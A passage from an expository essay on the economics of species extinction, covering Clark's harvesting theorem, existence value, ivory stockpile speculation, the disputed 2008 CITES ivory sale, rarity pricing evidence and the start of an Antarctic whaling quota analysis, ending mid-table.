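where h is the catch. The exponent β is the one that Burgess and colleagues estimated, and α is roughly the percentage by which the catch rises when effort rises by 1%. If boats get in each other's way, α is below 1. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn complained that Clark and colleagues had kept α at 1. Clark then showed that extinction never pays if α + β is greater than 1, whatever the discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay. (This assumes that the species has no minimum viable population.)

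Suppose an owner kills the same share of the herd every year. As the herd shrinks, the animals become harder to find, but the owner also needs fewer boats, so they get in each other's way less. When α + β is above 1, the first effect is larger and the cost per animal rises without limit. When the sum is exactly 1, as in Smith's assumption about fishing crews, the two effects cancel and the last animal costs no more to kill than the first.

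At Burgess and colleagues' median β of 0.56, an owner facing a fixed price would never kill off the stock if α were 1, because α and β would add up to 1.56, which is more than 1. Killing it off could pay only if crowding were severe enough to bring α down to 0.44 or below. But Munro and Sumaila report that Grafton and colleagues' own estimates of α and β add up to exactly 1 for one of the four fisheries in the 2007 study. Extinction could therefore pay in Grafton and colleagues' model of that fishery under some prices and discount rates, even if it does not pay under present ones.

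The theorem and the fishery estimates are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Clark has to assume that the last animals stay profitable to hunt and that the owner is impatient compared with how fast they breed. His critics have to assume that search costs keep climbing as the stock shrinks, that the price doesn't surge, and that the stock doesn't fall below a minimum viable population before those costs stop the hunting. Their assumptions look reasonable for many fish scattered over a wide area, but are much less safe for an animal that gathers in herds or becomes more valuable as it gets rarer.

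### Value that no owner collects

An owner who kills the last animals for profit may still leave people as a whole worse off. Many people who will never hunt or even see a rare whale are glad it exists and would pay something to keep it alive. Economists call this *existence value*. It is a *public good*, because someone who refuses to pay can enjoy knowing the whales are alive just as much as someone who pays. The owner therefore has no easy way to charge for it and, as Munro and Sumaila note, usually gives it very little weight.

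Suppose that killing costs nothing in the running example and the owner's discount rate is 12%, so the owner sells the whole herd. Suppose also that 200 people would each pay 0.02 a year for every living animal, for a total of 4 a year per animal, or 4% of its price. If the owner could collect that money, the last animals would yield up to 14% instead of 10%, and the owner would keep a herd of 100. Nobody collects it, so the herd is killed even though keeping 100 animals would be worth more to the owner and the 200 people combined.

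The same correction can be added to Clark's rule as another term in the yield. Munro and Sumaila say it can restrain a public manager even when search costs do not rise. Fraser and colleagues describe a model by Bertram and Quaas (2017) that includes the value of having many species in good numbers. In that model, extinction is never the best outcome. Munro and Sumaila add that society probably has a lower discount rate than a private owner, which gives the public another reason to want the animals kept.

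### Private ownership as a remedy

People kept recommending private ownership after *The Economics of Overexploitation*. The 1981 article *Resolving the Tragedy of the Commons* argued for private property rights in wildlife. In *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (1994), Swanson observes that most policies against extinction rest on models of open access, although Clark had shown that an owner could also kill the last animals.

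Ownership does have advantages. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn argue that fishers will accept smaller catches during a stock's recovery only if they expect to share in the gains, which requires secure rights for individuals or communities.

The vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, shows how well rights can work when live animals earn money. Hunters had nearly wiped it out in the high Andes. Fraser and colleagues report that the decline reversed only after local communities gained the right to shear the animals and sell the wool. In terms of Clark's rule, wool worth 5 a year from an animal worth 100 raises its yield by five percentage points. A species that is valuable only when dead provides no such income, so the owner of a herd has only its growth and cheaper hunting as reasons to wait.

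Ownership also has to be secure, because a yearly risk of losing the herd to the government or to poachers has much the same effect as a higher discount rate, as it did for the two hunters. Even secure ownership may come too late if the herd is already near its minimum viable population.

Clark, Munro and Sumaila therefore recommend setting the limits of privatization separately for each fishery. For a rare animal, a government would need to check how much the last ones would cost to kill, how fast they breed, what return their owner could earn elsewhere and how small a herd can survive. If killing them all would be most profitable for the owner, the government could grant title and still forbid hunting below a set number. It could also pay the owner for the animals' existence value. In the example above, 4 a year for each living animal would lead the owner to keep 100, provided somebody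 counted them.

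## The case that stockpiles reward a bet on extinction

In the cases so far, hunters sold each animal soon after killing it. Meat spoils, but a tusk or a rhino horn keeps for decades, so a dealer can buy one today and wait for a better price. A dealer with a full warehouse owns none of the living animals and competes with everyone who hunts them, but that competition ends if the species dies out.

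### When storing ivory pays

A dealer who stores a tusk gives up the interest that the money could have earned. Storage also costs something each year in rent, guards, bribes and the risk that police seize the ivory. Let P be today's price, P_T the price the dealer expects in T years, δ the interest rate and s the yearly storage cost as a share of the ivory's value. Storing pays if

P_T ≥ P(1 + δ + s)^T.

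Suppose the ivory of one animal sells for 100, interest is 5% and storage costs 3% a year. The ivory then has to sell for 108 next year, or 216 in ten years, to be worth keeping. If dealers expect more than that, they buy now and bid up today's price until waiting is no better than selling. If they expect less, they sell what they have.

Dealers can lose heavily on such a bet. Midgette and Gore cite estimated wholesale prices in China of $2,572 a kilogram in 2014, $1,000 in 2017 and $1,500 in 2020. At a cost of 8% a year, a dealer who bought in 2014 needed about $4,080 a kilogram by 2020 to break even. One who bought in 2017 needed only $1,260 and made a profit. These figures are rough because the price data are sparse and noisy.

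### An extinction that comes true because dealers expect it

Morcom and Kremer (2000), in *Elephants*, showed that when anyone can hunt a species, the expectation that it will become scarce can be enough to make it scarce. Dealers who think elephants will die out expect ivory to cost more later, so they buy and store it now. Their buying raises today's price, which attracts more poachers, and elephant numbers fall. If dealers expect elephants to survive, they have no reason to store ivory, so the price stays lower and the same population can survive. Both outcomes are *rational expectations equilibria*, meaning that the dealers' forecast turns out to be right.

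The herd that needs 150 animals to sustain itself survives when the ivory of one animal sells for 100, because hunting stops being profitable once 200 animals are left. But if dealers expect the herd to be dying out in ten years, when the ivory of one animal will sell for 300, they will pay up to 139 for it today, which is what the 300 is worth after ten years of interest and storage costs. At that price, hunting is profitable until 144 animals are left. That is too few to sustain the herd, so it dies out as the dealers expected.

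If they expect the herd to survive, they expect a price of 100 in ten years, which is worth only 46 today, so nobody stores ivory and the herd stays at 200. The animals, the hunters and the people who want ivory carvings are the same in both cases.

The table shows what a small dealer gains or loses, in today's money, while it is still possible to buy at 100.

| | Other dealers store, and the herd dies out | Other dealers don't store, and the herd survives |
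|---|---|---|
| **Buy and store** | 39 | −54 |
| **Buy nothing** | 0 | 0 |

Storing is profitable only if enough other dealers store too, so the dealers face a coordination problem with two equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma over the last herd, by contrast, killing was each hunter's most profitable choice whatever the other did. This dealer should store if the chance that the others will store is at least 58%.

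The repeated hunt also had two equilibria, but both hunters did better when the herd survived, so trust between them protected it. Dealers who already hold ivory do better when the herd dies out, because the value of each animal's ivory rises from 100 to 139. Greater trust between dealers therefore puts the herd in more danger.

Some herds have only the safe equilibrium. If buyers would switch to another material at any price above 200, a dealer who bought ivory for 100 could not profit from storing it for ten years, even if the species went extinct. The danger to a herd also depends on how strongly poachers respond to price. *Drivers and facilitators of the illegal killing of elephants* found more illegal killing at 64 African sites when ivory prices were higher, but cites a broader analysis in which poaching rose less than proportionately with price. If poachers respond weakly, dealers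 have to raise the price further to endanger a herd.

### A speculator who pays for the slaughter

Mason, Bulte and Horan (2012), in *Banking on extinction*, found two ways for a speculator with a large stockpile, acting alone, to keep poachers out of the market. The speculator can time sales to hold the price too low for poaching to pay, or can reduce the wild population until the animals are too scarce to be worth hunting. The more profitable choice depends on how many animals are alive and how large the stockpile is.

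Suppose the speculator wants hunters to cut the example herd from 200 to 100 in one season. Killing those 100 animals costs the hunters about 13,800. If the price holds at 100, they sell the ivory for 10,000, so the speculator has to add about 3,800. The remaining herd is below its minimum of 150 and, under Taylor and Weder's growth formula, shrinks to about 67 in ten years without any hunting. Even if the price climbs from 139 to 300 over those years, hunting stays unprofitable until about the tenth year, which leaves the speculator as the only seller until then.

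Ivory from each stockpiled animal gains 39 in today's money, so paying for the slaughter is profitable if the stockpile holds ivory from about 100 animals or more. A speculator with ivory from 200 animals gains 7,800 and spends 3,800.

If ten speculators hold the ivory of 20 animals each, each gains only 780, and none of them will spend 3,800 alone. Like hunters trying to agree on restraint, they have difficulty cooperating, but here the herd survives if they fail. Mason and colleagues conclude that betting on the extinction of the black rhino, their main application, is probably profitable if current speculators can collude.

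They also found that low discount rates and fast growth favour extinction. A patient speculator puts more weight on the high prices that follow extinction, and a fast-growing herd is a more serious competitor because it soon recovers if the speculator only holds down the price for a while. Clark's owner of a living herd, by contrast, was most likely to kill it when impatient and when the animals bred slowly.

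Farming can strengthen the incentive. As Annamiticus' *Rhino Killings Driven by Private Stockpiling and Trade Speculation* (2012) recounts, Mason and colleagues argue that someone who farms bears or tigers can profit from extinction in the wild indefinitely, whereas a store of ivory eventually runs out. They recommend moving private stocks into public hands, campaigning to reduce demand and keeping trade bans in force even after a species is extinct. A lasting ban would make it harder for stockpilers to profit from extinction.

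### Evidence of collusion and hoarding

Collusion is plausible. Midgette and Gore report that researchers matched the DNA of tusks from 49 seizures and found that as few as three cartels smuggled most of the ivory leaving Africa. Lopes finds evidence in *Transnational links in rhino poaching and the black-market price of rhino horns* that suppliers in South Africa and India coordinate their sales of horn.

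There is much less evidence that anyone is hoarding to profit from extinction. *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles* dated ivory from four large seizures between 2017 and 2019. In three of them, every sample's typical estimate put the elephant's death less than three years before the seizure. Fourteen seizures from 2002 to 2014 had given similar results. Traffickers evidently move most ivory quickly. But police mostly catch ivory in transit, and someone waiting for extinction would keep it in a warehouse, so these dates cannot rule out private hoards.

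For rhino horn, *Combating Rhino Horn Trafficking* notes that nobody had reported since 2009 that criminal syndicates were building speculative stocks.

Recent seizures also leave it unclear whether traffickers are betting on extinction. Mongabay's *Zambia seizes half-ton of ivory in major illegal wildlife crime operation* (2026) reports that Zambian authorities arrested ten people with 550 kilograms of ivory in March 2026. Stiles (2026), in *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?*, lists this among four major seizures that year, with others in Tanzania, Vietnam and Laos, and attributes them to organized crime. Traffickers also have to collect tusks to fill a shipment, so a large haul may not be a bet on extinction. Dating the tusks would help distinguish ivory held as a bet from ivory awaiting shipment.

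### Public stocks as a threat

Morcom and Kremer suggest two ways for a government to remove the bad equilibrium. If dealers trust its promises, the cheapest way may be to commit to tough action against poachers whenever the population falls below a set number. If they don't, it may be cheaper to build up a stock of ivory and threaten to sell it if the population falls.

In the example, a government could promise to sell ivory from its own stock at 200 if the herd began to collapse. Dealers would then expect no more than 200 in ten years, less than the 216 they need to make storing ivory worthwhile. If they believe the promise, they store nothing, the herd survives and the government never has to sell. The government's stock has to be large enough that dealers could not buy all of it and wait for a higher price.

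Some governments have plenty of ivory. Masendu (2026), in *Botswana holds multi-billion Pula in ivory stockpile*, reports that Botswana holds about 300 tonnes. That is about three years of the illegal trade before 2020, by the estimates Midgette and Gore cite. But Botswana cannot sell it under the rules of CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered species, so dealers have little reason to fear a sale. CITES members refused an ivory request at their 2025 conference, according to Jennifer D. (2026) in *CITES CoP20*.

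Thieves can also steal from public stocks. The fourth seizure that the radiocarbon researchers dated was in Uganda, and nine of its eleven samples were more than 30 years old. Much of that ivory carried inventory marks from a Burundian government store that officials had sealed in 1989.

Some conservationists would rather destroy the stocks. Conservation Action's *Why we should burn the ivory* argues that burning convinces speculators that governments are committed to ending the supply, so ivory is not worth hoarding. All countries with elephants would have to burn their stocks at the same time, or poachers and thieves would turn to those that did not. In Morcom and Kremer's model, however, a government that burns its ivory gives up its threat to sell it. Burning may also make private stocks more valuable. Midgette and Gore suggest that destroying stocks can help trafficking syndicates keep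 prices high.

### The 2008 ivory sale

CITES banned international trade in African elephant ivory in 1989. In July 2008 it allowed a single sale of government stocks from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. That autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45. Supporters expected the legal ivory to lower the price and make poaching less profitable. Opponents feared that it would attract buyers whom the ban had deterred, and that smugglers would pass off illegal ivory as legal.

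*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) describes one way to pass off smuggled ivory as legal. Larger legal carvings in China came with photo identity cards. Dealers sold the carvings, kept the cards and used them for similar carvings made from smuggled ivory.

Hsiang and Sekar measured the effect on poaching by the share of elephant carcasses at each monitored site that were illegal kills. Across 77 sites in Africa and Asia, the average share was 0.34 from 2003 to 2007 and 0.50 from 2008 to 2013. They estimate an abrupt rise of 0.13 in 2008. At a typical site, this means about 12 poached elephants a year instead of 7, an increase of roughly 66%. Ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by an estimated 71%. They found no matching change in natural elephant deaths, Chinese purchases of gold and diamonds, or the available figures for rhino, tiger and leopard poaching.

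CITES's technical advisers rejected the study. *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) says that poaching had been rising steadily since 2006, and that Hsiang and Sekar saw a jump only because they gave every site equal weight, however few carcasses it reported. The advisers add that other events around 2008, such as the financial crisis and a fall in shipping costs, could have increased poaching.

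In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the jump only at sites with few carcasses. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double the measured poaching rate. Reclassifying just seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year in Africa or China.

Hsiang and Sekar stand by their result. In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), they point out that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008. When they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses, the jump was still 0.128. The advisers had asked for weights based on carcass counts, which vary from year to year, and this difference in weighting may explain part of the disagreement. The World Bank's *Weekly links September 30* reports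 that Hsiang and Sekar, replying to Do and colleagues, blamed statistical and coding errors and said the result also held at large sites. Steady prices do not rule out an effect, because new buyers push the price up while easier smuggling pushes it down, and both lead to more poaching.

The timing is also uncertain. CITES announced its decision in July 2008, and yearly figures cannot show whether poaching rose before or after that. Hsiang and Sekar asked CITES for the monthly figures but did not get them. It is still not known whether the sale caused the increase, but the sale clearly did not bring the fall in poaching that its supporters had hoped for. By the advisers' own account, poaching kept rising until 2011, apart from a brief dip in 2009.

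The 2008 sale did not test Morcom and Kremer's threat, because the four governments sold their ivory without waiting for elephant numbers to collapse, and CITES barred them from proposing another sale for nine years. Even if Hsiang and Sekar are right, a government might still deter speculators with ivory it never sells. But if the population fell, the government would have to carry out its threat, and any new demand or cover for smuggling the sale created would come when elephants were scarcest. Dealers who expected the sale to attract more buyers would have less reason to fear it.

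## Whether prices really outrun the cost of finding the last animals

Speculators who bet on extinction and hunters who go after the last herd both count on prices rising as the animals disappear. The usual evidence is a price list on which rare species cost more than common ones. Such lists are easy to collect, but people often treat them as proof of three further claims. The four claims are:

- Rare species sell for more than common ones.
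- The price of a single species rises as its numbers fall.
- The price rises faster than the search cost.
- The hunter receives enough of the increase to keep hunting.

The anthropogenic Allee effect does not strictly depend on the first claim in the list. If a species' price rises as its population declines, it doesn't matter to the hunter whether that species ever cost more than another.

### Rare and common species side by side

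Courchamp and colleagues compared prices in three markets. In Papua New Guinea, villagers who sell butterflies to insect collectors get more for rarer species, even when each price is divided by the male's wingspan to allow for size. The correlation (Kendall's tau) is −0.39, so the rarer of two species costs more in roughly 70% of pairs, leaving ties aside.

For each of 57 species and subspecies of wild sheep, goats and their relatives, they divided the average price that tour operators advertised for a hunt in 2006 by the size of the world-record trophy. They scored rarity by combining a species' protection under local law, its CITES listing and its place on the Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. The correlation between this score and the size-adjusted price was −0.34, slightly weaker than for butterflies. They also compared prices at France's largest dealer in pet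 reptiles and amphibians. CITES-listed amphibians, lizards, snakes and turtles all cost more relative to their adult weight than unlisted ones.

The sheep and pet comparisons measure legal protection as much as rarity. Protection can raise prices by itself, because it means fewer hunting permits, more paperwork or greater risk for smugglers. Rare species may also be larger or more beautiful than common ones.

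In *Size, Rarity and Charisma*, Johnson, Kansky and colleagues (2010) tried to separate some of these influences. They collected 147 brochures from hunting operators at a 2004 convention in Reno, Nevada. The brochures listed prices for 159 kinds of African animals in ten countries. Most of the prices were for bovids, the family that includes antelopes and buffalo.

| Red List category | Average price to hunt a bovid |
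|---|---|
| Least concern | $610 |
| Conservation dependent | $1,482 |
| Near threatened | $1,641 |
| Vulnerable | $3,112 |

Size explains part of this fivefold difference. After allowing for country and size, Johnson and colleagues found that rarity accounted for about 10% of the variation in bovid prices. Among cats, body size alone predicted the price best. Rarity had no detectable effect on prices among jackals and foxes, or among baboons and monkeys. Hunters also paid more than size and rarity would predict for animals they admired, such as buffalo and sable antelope.

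Plants show a similar pattern. Earle (2019), in *Analyzing the Anthropogenic Allee Effect in cycad (Encephalartos species) populations*, compared 37 species of South African cycads, palm-like plants that collectors prize. In 2010, auction prices per centimetre were higher for rarer species and for those with smaller wild populations. According to Midgette and Gore, critically endangered succulent species sell for three to five times as much as less threatened ones.

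Rare species tend to cost more in markets for trophies, pets and collectors' plants. But comparing prices across species cannot show what would happen to the price of a common antelope if it became rare.

### What people do for an animal labelled rare

Experiments can control for differences between species by changing only the label. Angulo and Courchamp (2009), in *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time*, set up a website with two buttons, one for a slideshow of rare species and one for a slideshow of common species. Neither slideshow loaded, and the site recorded how long people waited. Of 2,560 visitors, about 58% tried the rare species slideshow first or tried only that one.

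The results for patience were mixed. Over the first six minutes, people waited longer for the rare species. But those who made only one attempt waited longer for the common ones, perhaps because they were saving the rare ones for last. The number of attempts did not differ significantly between rare and common species.

Clicking a button takes little effort, so *Fatal attraction* (Angulo, Deves and colleagues, 2009) tested whether visitors to a Paris zoo would do more to see a rare animal. People searched an empty terrarium for longer if a sign said it held a rare frog or gecko. More of them tried a door to see an animal if the sign called it rare, even when the sign also said it was several floors up. A water sprinkler across the path reduced the number of visitors by 36% for a rare species and 46% for a common one.

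The zoo experiments also tested whether people would pay or steal. When a sign asked for an extra €8, 3% of the groups that read it agreed to pay to see a rare species, and none agreed to pay for a common one. Visitors also stole 1,185 bean seeds in 25 days from two jars behind a fence. The seeds were all of the same variety, but visitors took more from the jar labelled "rare".

Rarity evidently attracts people even when they know nothing else about the species. The 3% who would pay €8 matter more to the theory than the average visitor, because a few determined buyers could be enough to drive a species extinct. But they amounted to only three or four groups, and €8 to look at an animal is far less than the price of an expedition to find one of the last.

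### One species as it declines

The best test is to follow a single species. White abalone, a shellfish that Californians eat as a delicacy, declined by more than 99.99%. Courchamp and colleagues found that its price rose steeply between 1972 and 1992 as the weight landed per boat fell. This supports the claim that price rises as a species declines, but buyers need not value rarity for this to happen, because they normally bid up the price of a popular food when less of it reaches the market.

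*Does change in IUCN status affect demand for African bovid trophies?* (Prescott, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) made a similar comparison across many species, using trophy prices from 2004 and 2010. Prices rose more for species whose Red List status had worsened than for the others. Because each species is compared with itself, fixed differences such as body size cannot explain the result. Tighter quotas could still explain it if governments issued fewer permits after a species' status worsened.

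Lion hunting shows how strong that effect may be. Johnson and colleagues report that one operator in western Zimbabwe charged $4,000 for a lion just before the government banned lion hunting there in 2005, and $30,000 in 2009. The increase reflects the supply of permits more than the number of lions.

Hausmann, Cortés-Capano and Di Minin (2023), in *Exploring the effects of market scarcity on consumers’ demand for rarity*, distinguish rarity in the wild from scarcity on the market. Buyers may want a scarce product to show off their status, because other people are buying it, because they resent a ban, or because they fear missing their last chance to buy. A government can therefore make a product more desirable by restricting sales, even if the number of living animals stays the same.

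The fear of missing out may explain another of Courchamp and colleagues' findings. They studied 133 species that CITES had moved over 30 years from Appendix II, which regulates trade, to Appendix I, which bans most commercial trade. Records showed illegal trade in 89 of them, and in 23 of these it peaked within a year of the change. If each species had a single peak at a random time, only about nine would have peaked in that three-year window. The timing therefore seems unlikely to be chance, but buyers may have been rushing to buy before the ban. The ban also made some previously legal sales illegal, which would raise recorded illegal trade without any new demand.

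The other 66 species had no such peak. In a separate comparison, Morton found no systematic change in traded volumes after species moved to a more or less threatened Red List category. This is evidence against the idea that news of a species becoming more threatened generally sets off a rush to buy it, although prices could have risen while volumes stayed the same.

Publicity does sometimes seem to raise the price of a rare animal. Soon after scientists described a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, its price abroad rose to as much as $2,000, and collectors hunted it almost to extinction in the wild. The turtle had been just as rare before scientists published the description, but buyers had not heard of it.

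Midgette and Gore hypothesize that scarcity can itself increase demand, which they call "accelerating demand for novel or exclusive assets". Their best example is succulents. Prices for threatened South African species rose from $1.25–2.50 in data published in 1998 to $7–12 in 2023, although some of this may be inflation. South African authorities seized 58,779 plants in 2019 and 1,129,870 in 2023. If sales grew along with seizures, a shrinking supply cannot explain the higher prices, and demand must have grown. But rarity may not be the reason, because succulents also became more fashionable.

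Their other examples are weaker. Pangolin trafficking appeared to grow for a while after CITES banned the trade, but a ban is not the same as a fall in pangolin numbers. They also cite the rise in ivory prices and seizures after the 2008 sale of government stocks, but that sale made ivory easier to buy, so it is an odd example of scarcity increasing demand.

### The last great auks

The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is the clearest case of collectors pursuing the last members of a species. Hunters had already killed most of the birds for meat, oil and feathers. Birkhead (2025) writes in *A portrait of the Great Auk* that museums rushed to obtain skins and dealers saw a chance to make quick money once people realised, in about 1800, how rare the auk was.

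In 1830 a volcanic eruption off Iceland nearly destroyed the last known colony of great auks. Dartmouth Library's *The Great Auk* reports that 60 birds survived and that museums and collectors, worried that the species might disappear, paid to have 48 of them killed. Paying was individually rational for each museum, as hunting was for the two hunters with the last herd, because a curator who held back could expect another museum to get the skin.

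*An 'Aukward' Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) describes the last hunts for the great auk. Hunters made several trips to the island of Eldey between 1830 and 1841 and sold the auks they killed there. Then nobody recorded a capture for three years. In June 1844 Carl Siemsen commissioned another expedition, which found two auks among the smaller seabirds. The men killed both and threw away their broken egg. Siemsen never received the birds, because the expedition's leader sold them to another man, who sold them to an apothecary in Reykjavik.

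Demand from collectors kept this hunt going after selling the birds for meat or feathers would have stopped being profitable. Siemsen was willing to back a search even after three years without a capture. But the price may not have had to rise very far, because the men knew which island to search and the trip would have cost about the same for 50 birds as for two.

Few prices survive from before 1844. *The Great Auk* (Parkin 1911), a record of British auctions, lists a stuffed bird that sold for ten guineas (£10.50) in 1806. Another stuffed bird sold for £94.50 in 1869. Three eggs that were sold more than once show how prices changed after the extinction.

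| Earlier sale | Later sale | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| £18 in 1851 | £225 in 1888 | 7.2% |
| £21 in 1856 | £315 in 1894 | 7.5% |
| £31.50 in 1865 | £168 in 1887 | 7.8% |

Anyone who had stored an egg profited, as a speculator betting on extinction would hope, but the money came too late to pay for any hunting. Collectors also may not have got the last bird. *When dates disagree*, which models the extinction date from sightings and radiocarbon dates, suggests that auks in the Northwest Atlantic may have outlasted those in Iceland.

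### Whether the price keeps up with the search

A rising price keeps hunters going only if it makes up for the animals they no longer find. If a day's kill falls by half, the price has to double to keep the day's income the same.

The abalone figures are close to a direct test, because catch per boat is a rough measure of how hard the animals are to find. Courchamp and colleagues describe price and catch as inversely proportional. If that is exactly right, a boat that caught half as much received twice the price and earned the same income. The price then rose as fast as search costs, but no faster. In Holden and McDonald-Madden's model, this is the borderline case, where the result depends on whether hunting was profitable in the first place.

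The Chinese bahaba is a more extreme case. People use the swim bladder of this large fish in traditional medicine. Courchamp and colleagues report that in the 1990s, 100 to 200 boats still pursued the fish but together caught fewer than six a year, less than 1% of the 1960s catch. One large swim bladder sold for $64,000 in the 1980s. Even if every fish brought that much, five fish among 100 boats would earn each boat an average of only $3,200 a year.

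That is probably too little to keep a boat at sea. The crews may have lived off other fish, as in opportunistic hunting, or accepted likely losses for a small chance at a very valuable catch. Either way, the fishing continued when the average income from bahaba probably did not cover its cost. The case is good evidence that a valuable species can stay in danger even when extremely rare, but it does not show that the price outran the search cost.

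Ivory prices have moved much faster than elephant numbers. According to Midgette and Gore, poachers in Kenya received about $15 a kilogram in 1999, nearly $190 in 2014 and about $52 in 2018. Africa's savanna elephants declined by 70% over about five decades, which in the Gordon–Schaefer model would make each remaining elephant a little over three times as expensive to find. The almost 13-fold price rise to 2014 appears to be far larger than that increase in search cost.

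But the price then fell by almost three quarters in four years. Elephants breed too slowly for a recovery in their numbers to explain that, so changing demand is a better explanation. Midgette and Gore attribute recent price falls to buyers losing interest in ivory, though they warn that the data are sparse and noisy. A price can rise faster than search costs for years because buyers are richer or want the product more, whether or not the animals are rare. Such a rise is just as dangerous for elephants while it lasts, but it may reverse before they are extinct.

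### How much reaches the hunter

As with pangolin scales, poachers get only a small part of what ivory sells for. In 2014, a Kenyan poacher received $190, about 7% of the $2,572 wholesale price in China, so traders may keep most of any rarity premium.

But the large markup also means that if elephants become harder to find, traders can afford to pay poachers more even if the retail price stays the same. Doubling the poacher's pay in 2014 would have added about 7% to the wholesale price, if traders passed on only the extra cost. Midgette and Gore argue that if other employers tried to lure poachers away, traders could outbid them without raising retail prices enough to put off many buyers.

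This weakens the argument that hunting can continue only if the price rises steeply. At most, traders could have raised the poacher's pay to the full $2,572, more than 13 times what it was. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, that would cut the population at which poaching stops being profitable to less than a thirteenth of its previous level. The most traders could really have paid is lower, because they also have to cover transport and bribes and bear the risk of arrest. Still, even without a rarity premium, a species with a large markup could decline a long way before search costs stopped the hunt.

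Whether traders would pay more depends on their bargaining power. A few pangolin traders buy scales from many scattered hunters, who usually have to take the price they are offered. Many of these hunters earn more from the meat than from the scales, and some catch pangolins while gardening or walking home, so almost any payment makes the catch worthwhile. Midgette and Gore conclude that changes in the price of scales may have surprisingly little effect on poaching.

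The Papua New Guinea butterflies are an exception because the recorded prices are those that villagers receive, and villagers do earn more for catching the rarer species. Some succulent poachers have carried printed research articles and location data to help them find rare plants, so the same research that tells collectors a species is rare may also lower the cost of finding it.

### The objection from trophy hunting

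Several of the price studies concern trophy hunting, where a higher price need not lead to more killing. In *Application of the Anthropogenic Allee Effect Model to Trophy Hunting*, Harris, Cooney and Leader-Williams object to applying the theory there. Besides their point about open access, they argue that a higher price for a rarer animal is not enough to show an anthropogenic Allee effect, and that the theory ignores features of animals' biology and behaviour that tend to limit the effects of hunting. They also want data from particular hunting areas, because totals for a whole species cannot show whether the theory explains overhunting in any one place.

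Zimbabwe's lions illustrate why a high price alone need not lead to more hunting. At $30,000 each, one lion brought in as much as seven or eight had at $4,000, so an operator could give up most of a quota without losing income. Johnson and colleagues argue that, for the theory's spiral to occur, a worse conservation status must also increase demand, and the authorities must respond by issuing more permits. If they issue fewer, the spiral stops. It may also help that in many species only a minority of adults carry trophies, although losing those animals can still harm a herd.

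The objection is convincing where someone sets and enforces a sensible quota, but less so where officials take bribes or set quotas without knowing how many animals there are. Harris and his co-authors themselves tell managers to look for corruption, insecure property rights and a failure to share the income with local people. A large enough rarity premium can also give even a secure owner a reason to keep a species scarce, as in the earlier example of an owner with 20 animals.

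### Data that would settle the dispute

Almeida, Hyde and Lockwood (2024) reviewed the evidence for the anthropogenic Allee effect in *How Do We Identify Anthropogenic Allee Effects in the Wildlife Trade?* They found substantial gaps, which they think make it impossible to judge how often the effect has contributed to extinctions. They propose a framework for collecting evidence that could identify when the effect is likely to be happening or could happen later, and recommend research into the market and ecological conditions that produce it.

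The most useful data would come from following one hunted population for many years. Researchers would need to record how many animals are alive, how many a hunter kills in a day, what that day costs and what the hunter is paid, since retail prices alone are not enough. They could then test whether a day's hunting still earns more than it costs as the population falls.

The price doesn't have to rise as much if the animals stay easy to find. At the median Burgess and colleagues found in fisheries, a 47% price increase would make up for a halving of the population.

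Even with a perfect record of this kind, researchers could mistake growing wealth or a new fashion for a rarity premium. Courchamp and colleagues think the only true test is to track how demand for one species changes as it becomes rarer, and they doubt that anyone can do this while prices, hunting and numbers are changing together. Natural experiments could help. A disease or an eruption that kills many animals without affecting buyers' incomes would show how the price responds to a sudden loss. A border closure that stops sales but leaves the wild population unchanged would show how much buyers respond to market scarcity alone.

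Researchers would also have to record what else the hunters sell, since income from other animals can keep them hunting when the rare species alone is no longer profitable. They would have to keep recording until very few animals were left, because a price that keeps pace with search costs while a population falls from 100,000 to 10,000 may fall behind long before only ten remain.

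## Whaling as a test of rivalry, impatience and restraint by treaty

The Antarctic whaling industry kept unusually good records. From the 1920s onwards, they show the numbers of whales, ships and boats in most seasons, and the price of whale oil. Governments also tried for decades to restrain the hunt by treaty. Researchers can therefore compare rivalry, impatience and rising prices as reasons why whalers nearly exterminated the blue whale. In 2004, Trevor Branch and two colleagues estimated that about 239,000 blue whales lived in the Antarctic before whaling and about 360 in 1973.

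### From open competition to one shared quota

In the mid-1920s, Norwegian companies began using factory ships with a ramp in the stern. Small, fast catcher boats harpooned the whales, and the factory crew hauled them up the ramp and boiled them down for oil, far from any port. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* reports that 17 factories with 61 catchers killed 14,000 whales in the 1927/28 season. Three seasons later, 41 factories with 200 catchers killed more than 40,000, and over 80% of the oil came from blue whales.

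All this oil brought the price down, and in 1932 the whaling companies themselves made the first agreement to limit the catch, mainly to raise the price again. They capped the total and gave each expedition a quota that it could sell. The agreement lasted two seasons. Unilever, which both produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, stopped cooperating. A Norwegian company recommended that everyone keep their ships at home, then announced that it had already sold its own oil for the next two seasons to Unilever. Germany and Japan also sent fleets, and in 1937/38 whalers killed 46,000 whales.

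After the war, 15 governments signed a whaling convention and set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to run it. The IWC inherited a limit of 16,000 *blue whale units* a season for all the Antarctic factory fleets combined. The companies had devised the unit in the 1930s to compare species by the oil they yielded. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Three scientists had proposed the limit without knowing how many whales there were, and the Norwegian among them admitted that if it was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past".

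The convention barred the IWC from dividing the limit between countries or ships. Each factory reported its catch weekly to an office in Norway, which estimated when the total would reach the limit and closed the season for everyone on that date. Until then, any fleet could take as many whales as it could catch.

### Why the quota did not stop the race

Suppose 20 fleets, each with 12 catcher boats, share a catch limit of 15,000 units and divide it in proportion to their number of boats. Each fleet gets 750 units. An extra boat costs a fleet the value of 40 units. The table shows what one fleet earns, in units, after paying for any extra boat.

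| | The other 19 fleets keep 12 boats | The other 19 fleets add a boat |
|---|---|---|
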